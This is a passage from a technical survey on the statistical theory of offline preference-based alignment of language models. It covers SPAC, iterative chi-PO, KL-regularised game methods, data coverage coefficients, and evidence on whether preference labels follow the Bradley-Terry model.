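A poor choice of λ need not do much harm. Cheng and colleagues prove that the solution of their game is at least as good as the policy that collected the data, however much weight the critic gives to fitting the data. Their result requires realisability but no particular coverage. The decomposition above gives a similar result for SPAC-T. With π_ref as the comparator, the underestimate is zero, so the term κ²C_q²/λ disappears. As long as λ is much smaller than n, the mixture is nearly as good as π_ref, given enough data and small enough steps.

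The guarantee covers the mixture but not the last policy. In the four-action table, a developer who kept only π₄ would lose 0.27, almost as much as with DPO. Using the mixture requires storing every round's model, while choosing the best round requires evaluating new responses, which is difficult with a fixed dataset. Cheng and colleagues, whose method also lacks a guarantee for the last policy, reported results for both the final policy and the best of nine checkpoints. On one simulated task with a hopping robot, the final policy had a median score of 85.6, compared with 102.8 for the best checkpoint.

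### The 2024 experiment

Ji and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by GPT-4. They ran three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, with a single random seed. They evaluated the model by its average score on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning rather than how much people like the responses. The model scored 60.10 before training and 61.95 after two epochs of DPO on the whole dataset.

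| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

Nearly three quarters of SPAC's final lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the score from 39.65 to 36.01, while SPAC finished at 40.86.

The trained version differs from the theorem's. With R = 1, C_q = 4, 20,000 comparisons and a logarithmic term equal to 16.8, the λ derived above is about 1,300, but the researchers used λ = 1 because very large values can make training numerically unstable. To compensate, they put the part of the loss that compares the baseline with the policy's own response inside a log-sigmoid.

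This change turns that part into a DPO-style loss on invented comparisons, in which the dataset's responses are always preferred to the policy's own. The loss is now bounded below, and each invented comparison loses weight as the policy learns it. But at the start of a round the weight is one half, as if λ were 2 rather than 1,300. The critic also no longer minimises the quantity the proof uses, so the theorem doesn't cover the trained model.

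The invented comparisons were probably mostly correct here, because models much stronger than the 7B model wrote UltraFeedback's responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating better models rather than from pessimism. SPIN, which used the labels only to select demonstrations, also beat DPO after one round. Its TruthfulQA score after that round was 57.66, higher than SPAC's in any round. The labels seem to have helped in later rounds, though, when SPIN declined and SPAC didn't.

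SPAC also replaced its reference policy after every round, whereas DPO kept the original one. Three rounds of DPO with an updated reference and no critic term would have shown how much updating the reference contributed.

### Can anyone implement it faithfully?

Huang and colleagues list SPAC among the methods that are "not feasible to implement in a way that is faithful to theory". Tengyang Xie is an author of both papers. The criticism is fair for the version that Ji and colleagues trained, which changed the loss, used a far smaller λ, ran three rounds and evaluated single policies instead of the mixture.

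Other methods share some of SPAC's difficulties. For preferences that don't come from a reward, Huang and colleagues propose an iterative method that also assumes realisability at every round and returns a mixture. χPO needs the coverage coefficient to set β, and its guarantee also fails when other models wrote the responses.

SPAC's theory also has an advantage over χPO's because its coefficient takes the reward class into account. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods they criticise have tighter coverage conditions, which their own techniques appear unable to achieve. In the citation example, suppose π_ref gives the rare response once in a billion times and the common one correspondingly more often. For the policy that always gives the rare response, χPO's coefficient is then a billion, but C_q² is only about 23. In SPAC's theory, the rarity mainly affects c_KL, which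 is 20.7. Compared with the original example, where π_ref gives the rare response 1% of the time, SPAC-T needs about 4.5 times as many rounds and about 50% more comparisons.

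## When preferences do not come from a reward

All the guarantees so far assume that every response has a true reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Without that assumption, there may be no single best response, and the data must cover more than one good policy.

### Cycles and the minimax winner

A general preference function gives the probability P(a ≻ b | x) that a person prefers response a to response b for prompt x. Its only constraint is that P(a ≻ b | x) and P(b ≻ a | x) sum to one. Huang and colleagues rescale it to a margin,

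ℓ(a, b) = 2 · P(a ≻ b) − 1,

which is 1 if everyone prefers a, 0 for a tie and −1 if everyone prefers b. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the margin, a property called skew symmetry.

Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A the highest reward, but a policy that always writes A loses to C 60% of the time. If the dataset compares A and C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit gives C the highest reward, but C loses to B 70% of the time.

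The usual target in this setting is the minimax winner, the policy with the best average margin against its strongest rival:

π_MW = the π that maximises the minimum over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

In the example, the minimax winner outputs A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Each response then beats it half the time, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. If preferences come from a reward, the policy that always outputs the highest-reward response is a minimax winner. The concept of a minimax winner comes from voting theory, where cycles of this kind are an old problem.

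The duality gap measures how far a learned policy π̂ is from this target:

DG(π̂) = max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

Because the preference margin is skew-symmetric, the gap is twice the largest margin by which any policy beats the one being evaluated. The policy that always writes A has a gap of 0.4, because C beats it by 0.2.

### Playing against copies of itself

Skew symmetry also means that one policy can play both sides of the game. Self-play trains a policy against itself, and the reward for a response is its average margin over the policy's current responses. SPAC's self-play is different because it uses its rounds to search for a pessimistic reward. If the policy in the example starts by writing A, B and C equally often, A has the highest average margin, so the policy shifts towards A. Once A is common, C becomes the better choice, and the policy may keep cycling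 unless the method averages over rounds or adds a penalty.

Three methods from 2024 made this approach popular for language models. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and others, has a rater or a preference model compare several responses from the current policy. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and others, used GPT-4 to judge new responses. A different method with the same name as SPO, abbreviated SPPO and developed by Wu and others, used a small preference model trained beforehand. All three therefore need judgements on responses that the policy generates during training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* that most game-based alignment research is online in this sense.

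With a fixed dataset, the learner has to fit a preference function first and then solve the game it defines. Errors in that function on rarely compared pairs distort the policy, much as errors in a fitted reward do.

### Why covering the winner is not enough

When preferences come from a reward, pessimistic methods need the data to cover only the comparator. Huang and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems with the same prompts, policies and reference policy but different preferences. In each problem, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2 everywhere, and the learner knows that one of two preference functions is correct. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems. A gap of 1/8 means some rival policy beats the learned policy about 53% of the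 time.

A small example with responses D, E and F shows how this can happen. The table gives the percentage of people who prefer the first response in each pair.

| | D against E | D against F | E against F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Problem 2 | 50 | 0 | 75 |

Suppose π_ref writes D and E equally often and never writes F. Every informative comparison is then between D and E, and in both problems each is equally likely to be preferred. The policy that always writes D is a minimax winner in the first problem, and the policy that always writes E is one in the second. Both policies have a density ratio of 2 relative to π_ref.

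A learner that guesses wrongly loses to F every time. Mixing D and E equally is safer, but F still wins 62.5% of the time in either problem. The best hedge is to give each response a third of the time, but some rival still wins 58% of the time, which leaves a gap of 1/3. A pessimistic learner can find this hedge but cannot improve on it.

Bradley–Terry preferences rule out this example. If D and E tie, they have the same reward and must do equally well against F, so the learner can tell they are equally good without seeing F. The guarantee also means something different in a game, because a policy's value there depends on its strongest rival, which may be a response missing from the data. With rewards, an uncovered response can be better than the comparator without changing the comparator's value.

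### Unilateral concentrability

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, identified unilateral concentrability as the data coverage needed to solve these games offline. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Unilateral concentrability requires the data to cover every pair in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays any strategy. This requirement is weaker than covering all pairs but stronger than covering only the equilibrium.

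Cui and Du use two games that differ in a single payoff to show why the deviations matter. Player 1 chooses a row and wants a high payoff, while player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The data never contain the pair (a₂, b₁) and contain the other three pairs equally often. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2, so the data cover the equilibrium in both games. But the missing payoff determines whether player 1 should leave (a₁, b₁) and whether player 2 should leave (a₂, b₂). Any strategy pair the learner returns has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games. These payoffs are not skew-symmetric, so Huang and colleagues needed a separate construction for preferences.

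Cui and Du's method uses a pessimistic estimate for each player. Under unilateral concentrability, it achieves a gap of order √(C* · S · A · B · H³/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where C* is the coverage coefficient, S the number of states, A and B the numbers of actions, and H the number of steps. They also prove that no weaker coverage assumption is enough for all games, though a particular game may need less.

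For preferences, Huang and colleagues define the coefficient as

C_uni = the largest value of [ π(a)/π_ref(a) ] · [ π_MW(b)/π_ref(b) ],

over all prompts, responses a and b, and rival policies π in the class. Take the earlier example in which π_ref gives the common, uncommon and rare responses with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the minimax winner always gives the uncommon response, covering the winner against itself requires a coefficient of 11.1², or about 123. Covering it against a rival that always gives the rare response requires 1,111, and covering every pair requires 10,000.

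In preference alignment, this condition is at least as strong as all-policy concentrability, because the winner's largest density ratio is never below 1. If a rival can be any policy, C_uni is at least one over the smallest reference probability, so it is at least 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens. A useful guarantee has to restrict the rivals or the possible preference functions, or replace C_uni with something less demanding.

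### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues take the last of these routes with an iterative version of χPO:

1. Fit a skew-symmetric margin ℓ̂ from a class L by least squares, with a target of 1 for each preferred response against the other one.
2. Draw m new response pairs from π_ref. These pairs need no labels.
3. Start from π₁ = π_ref. In round t, draw a response b_t from π_t for each prompt and use r_t(a) = ℓ̂(a, b_t) as the reward. Fit π_{t+1} by regression on the unlabelled pairs.
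4. After T rounds, return a mixture that picks one of the policies π₁ to π_T at random.

The regression aims for the policy that maximises r_t minus the χPO penalty for leaving π_ref and a second penalty for leaving π_t. With φ(z) = z + log z and a step size η, setting the derivative to zero gives

β φ(π_{t+1}/π_ref) = [ η · r_t + β φ(π_t/π_ref) ] / (1 + η) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

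The new implicit reward is therefore a weighted average of the latest reward and the old implicit reward. The method needs only ordinary regression, whereas an earlier pessimistic method by Ye and others (2024) searches a confidence set of preference functions.

The guarantee applies to every coverage level C at once. Up to constants, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

DG(π̂) ≤ s(C) + C · [ V_max · log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||L|/δ)/√n ].

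Here s(C) is how much better the strongest rival does against the learned policy than the strongest covered rival, meaning one whose χ²-divergence from π_ref is at most C for every prompt. If s(C) is small, some covered rival exploits the learned policy nearly as well as any other rival. Huang and colleagues call this a local coverage condition. For example, suppose we add to responses A, B and C a paraphrase of C that π_ref never writes. A rival that always writes the paraphrase makes C_uni infinite, but it exploits the learned policy no better than a rival that always writes response C. In the example with D, E and F, s(C) stays large because no covered response can substitute for F.

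If every policy in the class has a divergence of at most C, s(C) is zero and the gap is of order C/√n, so the number of comparisons grows with C²/ε². (The paper's discussion gives C/ε², which doesn't follow from the bound.)

Two of the method's three assumptions are that L contains the true margin and that Π contains the exact solution of the update for every current policy in Π and every margin in L. Because the update averages implicit rewards, the second assumption is close to the convexity condition that the original χPO did not need. It is also much stronger than realisability for DPO, which concerns a single target policy.

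The third assumption is that the quantity the regression fits, (1 + 1/η)Δ − Δ′/η, is at most V_max in absolute value for any two policies in Π. Here Δ is the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt under the new policy, and Δ′ is the gap under the old one. The theorem sets η = 1/T. If the old policy is π_ref, then Δ′ = 0, so V_max must be at least T/2 if any policy in Π has Δ = 0.5.

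V_max must therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Huang and colleagues point out that V_max affects only the term with m, so more unlabelled pairs can compensate. But when V_max grows at that rate, keeping that term as small as the other takes on the order of n³ unlabelled pairs, or about a trillion for 10,000 comparisons.

### A fast rate without pessimism

The other 2026 results add the KL penalty to the game. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from each player's payoff, with η = 1/β in the paper's notation. This makes the equilibrium unique. With a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, each player at equilibrium chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 41%, 16% and 42%. No other policy beats this one more than 51% of the time.

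Their method fits the margin by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, without a confidence set or any other form of pessimism. If the class G of candidate margins contains the true one, the duality gap of the penalised game is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × (1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|G|/δ)/n.

Ye and others had obtained only a 1/√n rate for penalised games. The coefficient C_uni here depends on the class of margins, so it reflects only errors that some pair of candidates in G could produce. It can be far smaller than the density-ratio version.

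The proof rests on the stability of the equilibrium, meaning that a small error in the margin moves it only slightly. For preferences, both players have the same equilibrium policy, and the argument is short. Let π* be the true equilibrium and π̂ the fitted one. Each is the best KL-regularised response to itself:

π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r*/β) and π̂ ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β),

where r*(a) is the true margin of a averaged over responses from π*, and r̂(a) is the fitted margin averaged over responses from π̂. Taking logarithms and averaging the difference under each policy gives

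β · [ KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂) ] = Σ (π̂(a) − π*(a)) · (r̂(a) − r*(a)).

The difference r̂ − r* has two parts. One is the error in the fitted margin when the opponent is π*, which we can call e(a). The other comes from changing the opponent from π* to π̂, and it contributes

Σ (π̂(a) − π*(a)) · ℓ̂(a, b) · (π̂(b) − π*(b)),

summed over a and b. This sum is zero, because swapping a and b reverses the sign of every term. Only e(a) is left. If E is its largest absolute value, the right-hand side is at most E times the total absolute difference between the policies. The left-hand side is at least β times the square of that difference, by a standard inequality between KL divergence and absolute difference. So

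Σ |π̂(a) − π*(a)| ≤ E/β.

Only the error against π* therefore matters, and unilateral concentrability controls it. The data don't need to cover pairs in which both responses come from the learned policy.

The rate is fast for the same reason as in reward-based problems. A policy's penalised shortfall against its best response grows at most quadratically with the error in the rewards. Since π̂ is within E/β of π*, the rewards it responds to are wrong by at most E · (1 + 2/β), and the duality gap is at most (E²/β)(1 + 2/β)². The average of E² over prompts is at most C_uni times the mean squared error on the data, and that error shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

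The coverage assumption makes it less surprising that this works without pessimism. Pessimism protects against overrated responses that the data don't cover, but unilateral concentrability already requires good estimates for every response a rival policy might produce. DPO also has a guarantee without pessimism if the data cover all policies, so the new result improves the rate rather than the coverage requirement.

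Chen and colleagues call the penalty itself implicit pessimism, since a response that π_ref almost never generates keeps a negligible probability whatever its estimated value. This holds only for extremely rare responses, because at β = 0.1 the penalty still allows the odds of one response over another to rise by a factor of about 485 million.

### What a weak penalty costs

The factor 1/β + 1/β³ grows quickly as the penalty weakens. The table assumes C_uni = 100, a logarithmic term of 16.8, a target gap of 0.1 and a constant of 1.

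| β | 1/β + 1/β³ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,010 | 17 million |
| 0.05 | 8,020 | 135 million |

Even more comparisons are needed if the goal is the original minimax winner, without the penalty. As in reward-based problems, achieving an unpenalised gap of ε requires β of order ε. The factor 1/β³ then makes the number of comparisons grow like 1/ε⁴, whereas a slow-rate guarantee without this factor needs only 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore useful mainly when the goal is the penalised equilibrium.

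Computing the equilibrium exactly also takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues analyse a self-play version. Both players start at π_ref. In round t, counting from zero, each player's log-ratio moves a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the way towards the best response to the opponent's current policy, so the first update goes all the way and later ones move a smaller fraction. The gap after T rounds has the same statistical term plus an error of order 1/(β√T). Unlike in SPAC and iterative χPO, the guarantee covers the last policy, so no mixture needs to be stored.

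These rounds require no new labels, but the method may need many of them. The paper's lemmas bound the optimisation error by 24/(β√(T + 1)), so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with β = 0.1 takes about 5.8 million rounds. The theory also allows every policy with the same support as π_ref and assumes exact updates. It avoids the strong policy realisability assumption of iterative χPO only because it ignores the errors a neural network would make in representing each update.

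### More steps and more players

Chen and colleagues extend the approach to Markov games, in which each action also affects the next state. They have in mind conversations with several turns and tasks where a model uses tools. Their method works backwards from the last step, fitting the value of each pair of actions by regression and solving a small penalised game in every state. The stated error is of order

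(H⁵/β + H⁹/β³) · C_uni · log(|Q|/δ)/n,

where H is the number of steps and Q is the class of value functions. A self-play version adds an error of order H⁴/(β√T).

However, the theorem has a side condition that almost no problem satisfies. Let α be the smallest positive probability that the reference policies give to any action. The condition rearranges to

1/β + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²).

If a reference policy ever randomises between two actions, α is at most 1/2, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69, while the right-hand side is never above 0.25. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policies are deterministic. Any other policy then has an infinite penalty, so there is nothing to learn. As printed, the theorem doesn't establish a fast rate for language models in multi-turn conversations, although a better analysis might.

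*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) allows m players whose rewards need not sum to zero. It also changes the coverage condition so that one player deviates while the others follow their reference policies instead of an unknown equilibrium. Developers know the reference policies, so they can estimate the coverage coefficient before training. But when two responses are drawn independently from π_ref, this coefficient is the largest density ratio of any policy to π_ref, so the condition becomes all-policy concentrability.

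For a Nash equilibrium, the error of Chen and Zhang's method again shrinks like 1/n. Skew symmetry no longer holds, but the players choose independently, so the first-order errors in a player's current value and best-response value cancel. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so they also give a simpler iterative method for coarse correlated equilibria. In these equilibria, the players' choices may be correlated, but no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. The correlation prevents the cancellation, and the error is of order 1/√n + 1/T, ignoring logarithms.

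Both statistical bounds depend on e^(m/β), where m is the number of players, because each player's equilibrium policy can differ from its reference policy by a factor of up to e^(1/β). The Nash bound contains e^(m/β) itself, and the other bound contains its square root. With two players, e^(m/β) is about 7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

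## Whether real preference data meet the conditions

Most of the guarantees so far assume that both responses in every pair come from π_ref, that the data cover a good comparator, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Many public datasets contain responses from other models, and their labels probably depart from Bradley–Terry. It is largely unknown how well these datasets cover good policies, though there is some indirect evidence.

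### Who wrote the responses

A developer can satisfy the theory's assumption by sampling from its own fine-tuned model and paying people to compare the samples. Reusing a public dataset is cheaper, but its responses come from other sources. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 60,000 prompts, and *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) reports that its responses come from models ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes four responses per prompt, each with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Researchers turn these ratings into preferences or relabel pairs of responses with a model of their choice.

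With such data, the coverage coefficient has to compare a policy with the pool of models instead of with π_ref. Kim and colleagues say their lower bound needs this substitution, and *Beyond RLHF* (2025) builds its theory around a separate model that generates the responses. The substitution can make the coefficient much smaller. If GPT-4 and nine other models each write a tenth of the responses, the pool gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that GPT-4 gives it, so a policy that answers exactly as GPT-4 does has a coefficient of at most 10. Samples from a 7B model would probably cover that policy far less well.

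However, good coverage of GPT-4 makes realisability harder to believe, because the two together imply that a 7B model can nearly match GPT-4. The starting model, π_ref, also no longer has a concentrability coefficient of 1. If it is not in the pool, its coefficient can be very large, and the bound no longer guarantees that training won't make the model much worse.

Correcting for off-policy data also requires knowing which distribution the responses came from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a proper correction weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. *WPO* (2024) uses only the current policy's probability, normalised for length. That would be correct if the original model gave every response the same probability, which no language model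 does. The 2025 paper still found that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

### Density ratios multiply over tokens

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token can become very large over a whole response. If every token is 1.05 times as likely under π as under π_ref, a 200-token response is about 17,000 times as likely.

The averaged coefficient C^π grows more slowly, but still exponentially if tokens are independent. Suppose each token is a choice between two words. The reference policy chooses them equally often, and π chooses the first 55% of the time. Each token then multiplies C^π by (0.55² + 0.45²)/0.5 = 1.01. After 500 tokens, C^π is about 145, and the typical guarantee with the earlier inputs requires 24 million comparisons instead of 168,000.

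The reward-class coefficient C_r can stay much smaller. Suppose the reward is known to be some multiple of the number of times the first word appears. Over 500 tokens, π uses this word 25 times more than π_ref on average. Two responses from π_ref differ in this count by a root mean square of √250 ≈ 16, so the data contain differences of the relevant size. C_r² is therefore 25²/250 = 2.5.

| Tokens | Largest ratio | C^π | C_r² |
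|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,000 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 5 × 10^20 | 145 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 6 × 10^82 | 440 million | 10 |

C_r² grows in proportion to length because the only possible error is in one number, the value of the first word, and every comparison helps to estimate it. Kim and colleagues use a related measure based on the covariance of features, and note that it may be far smaller than the largest density ratio. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) describes learnable problems in which that ratio is infinite. But nobody knows a short list of features that determines what people like in a text, so it is hard to say how much of this reduction applies to language models.

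C^π can also be small when responses are long. A policy that samples only from the best tenth of π_ref's responses to each prompt makes each of those responses exactly ten times as likely as π_ref does, so its coefficient is 10 at any length. The token ratios in each response multiply to 10, so in a long response most of them must be close to 1. The exponential growth in the table comes from a policy that changes every token independently, which a good comparator need not do.

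Probability ratios become unstable in practice, even between closely related models. In reinforcement learning, the model that generated a response is often a slightly older copy of the one being trained, and a ratio of their probabilities can correct for the difference. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this ratio grows exponentially with length. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the ratios can span several orders of magnitude for long agent trajectories.

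### Attempts to measure coverage

Nobody appears to have published a measured coverage coefficient for a preference dataset. Calculating one for single-policy concentrability requires knowing the comparator policy, which is unknown if it is the optimal policy, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It also requires the probabilities of the responses under the data distribution, which are usually unknown when other people's models wrote the responses.

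If both policies are known, one can estimate C^π from samples. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) monitors training with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the density ratios divided by the sum of their squares. For n responses from π_ref, the ratios average about 1 and their squares average about C^π, so the effective sample size is about n/C^π. With a coefficient of 145, 33,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 228. But the effective sample size is never below 1, so an estimate of C^π from 1,000 responses cannot exceed 1,000. If the sample misses the rare responses with very large ratios, coverage looks much better than it is.

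*Advantage Matching* (2026) reports the smallest, average and largest whole-response ratios during reinforcement learning. The average departed from 1, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. A mismatch alone would not change the average, because the ratio averages 1 for any two policies as long as the sampling policy can produce every response the other can. The departure suggests that the samples missed some large ratios or that the recorded probabilities were slightly wrong. Either problem would also affect an attempt to measure C^π.

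The coefficient is simpler to measure on tasks with checkable answers, using success rates. If π_ref answers a problem correctly with probability p, the policy that keeps only its correct responses has a coefficient of 1/p, so a success rate of 20% gives a coefficient of 5, however long the answers are. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) cites several studies of repeated sampling as evidence that standard models cover good responses on standard tasks. The average over prompts can still be large, because hard prompts contribute most of it. If the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, the coefficients are 2 and 1,000, and their average is 501.

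Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the coverage profile, a measure that extreme density ratios affect less. It is the share of a policy's responses whose density ratio is at least N. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task with a known data distribution and varied the sequence length. The KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not grow. In another run, the coverage profile worsened during training even as the KL divergence improved.

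A good coverage profile is useful even when C^π is infinite. If 1% of π's responses have a ratio of at least 100 and are replaced with fresh draws from π_ref, no ratio of the new policy exceeds 101, and its expected reward is lower by at most 1% of the reward range. Guarantees that hold for every comparator at once also apply to this new policy. However, the experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues concerned next-token training on a synthetic task. They also stress that neither the profile nor the KL divergence can be estimated in general without the data's true probabilities.

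### Do the labels follow Bradley–Terry?

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that they prefer A to C at least 73% of the time, and the preferences form a cycle only if that figure is below 50%. A figure of 75% would therefore contradict Bradley–Terry without creating a cycle. No reward function would then fit the preferences exactly under Bradley–Terry, so reward realisability would fail for every reward class, however large the network.

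Cycles in recorded labels are weak evidence against Bradley–Terry by themselves, because noise also produces them. If the three responses follow Bradley–Terry with these probabilities, collecting one label per pair gives a cycle about 13% of the time, and 25% of the time if the responses are equally good.

This matters for interpreting tests of AI judges, which now label much of the data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that judgements of long answers to questions violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo generally became less consistent as the compared models became closer in quality. Noise around a single ranking would produce the same pattern. *ELSPR* (2025) attributes cycles to near-ties and also to conflicting criteria, since one response may be the most rigorous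 and another the most vivid, so that no single ranking respects every criterion. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out cycles as a sign of unreliable judgements, but warns that this could remove valid preferences if the intransitivity is genuine.

Repeated comparisons can separate these explanations. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented every pair to every model several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. They then tested whether any single ranking plus independent noise could produce the observed violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and rejected this in nearly all cases. Significant intransitivity remained when they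 held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The proposed explanation for the intransitivity is that each model mixes several consistent rankings. Such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. But in eight of the 29 fits, the mixture put practically all its weight on one ranking, even though the earlier test had found intransitivity in those cases too. Mixing therefore can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differ quite a bit from ordinary preference data, with jokes probably the closest.

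AI judges can also be inconsistent in their stated confidence. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry rankings to judgements of summaries, using either the judges' probabilities or only which summary they favoured. Using only the choices often worked as well or better. For one 7B judge, the rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.36 using choices and 0.33 using probabilities. If the probabilities followed Bradley–Terry, discarding them would lose information.

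When the preferences come from people, disagreement between labellers is probably the larger problem. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, if every pair had the same reward gap, this rate would imply a gap of about 1.65, with each labeller picking the better response 84% of the time. Groups of perfectly consistent labellers with different tastes could also produce the same rate.

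Pairwise labels often can't distinguish such cases. Suppose that half the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as if everyone were indifferent. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Complete rankings would show the difference, because B is always in the middle in the first case and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that identifying types of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses.

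Disagreement can also produce majority cycles even when every person is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) randomly drew the share of people with each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and found cycles in about 6% of these hypothetical populations. Chawla and colleagues analysed real people's answers to the moral dilemmas, and their model needed the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings.

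The way a dataset is built can hide cyclic preferences. If researchers label each pair by comparing total scores, as UltraFeedback's ratings allow, the labels cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* obtained cycles from the same dataset by choosing three responses and judging each pair on a different quality. Neither method measures how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

### One label per pair

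Most pairs have only one label, which leaves the strength of the preference undetermined. Let Δ be the difference in implicit rewards between the preferred response and the other one. If three of four labellers prefer a response, the loss is smallest at Δ = log 3, or about 1.1. With a single label, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which is 0.31 at Δ = 1, 0.007 at Δ = 5, and keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately therefore keeps increasing Δ. At β = 0.1, even Δ = 5 changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

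Because labels are noisy, some of these pairs move in the wrong direction. When the true reward gap is 1, the single label favours the worse response 27% of the time, and the fitted log-ratio then tends to minus infinity. These errors cancel over many pairs only if the pairs share parameters, so that fitting one label worsens the fit to others.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, observed something like this in training. For each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, they estimated how much training on it would improve two small models' performance on separate validation data. They then continued DPO training on the third of the pairs with the highest estimates. On a test set, the average reward gap kept rising, but the loss fell and then rose. This can happen when a few gaps become very large and the others shrink.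 For example, if two pairs both have a gap of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the gaps become 10 and −1, the average gap rises to 4.5, but the average loss rises to 0.66.

Training also becomes less stable in this regime, because the curvature of the loss approaches zero as the gap grows. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites this as one explanation for overoptimisation in DPO.

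### Own responses or other models' responses?

Researchers have trained the same model on its own responses and on other models' responses, which is the closest available test of the effect of coverage. The theory doesn't predict that either source is always better. A model's own responses match the assumption about π_ref, but they cover a much better policy only if the model sometimes writes much better responses. Other models' responses may cover a better comparator but cover the starting policy poorly. These experiments can show whether the source matters, but they can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of response quality and variety, which also change with the source.

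Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, took prompts from UltraFeedback and used the same preference model, PairRM, to label both UltraFeedback's responses and those of the model being trained. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the trained model's own responses.

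| Model | Before | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses | Own preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22 |

(The paper's formula for the last column has the two sources reversed, but its algorithm and conclusions fit this reading.)

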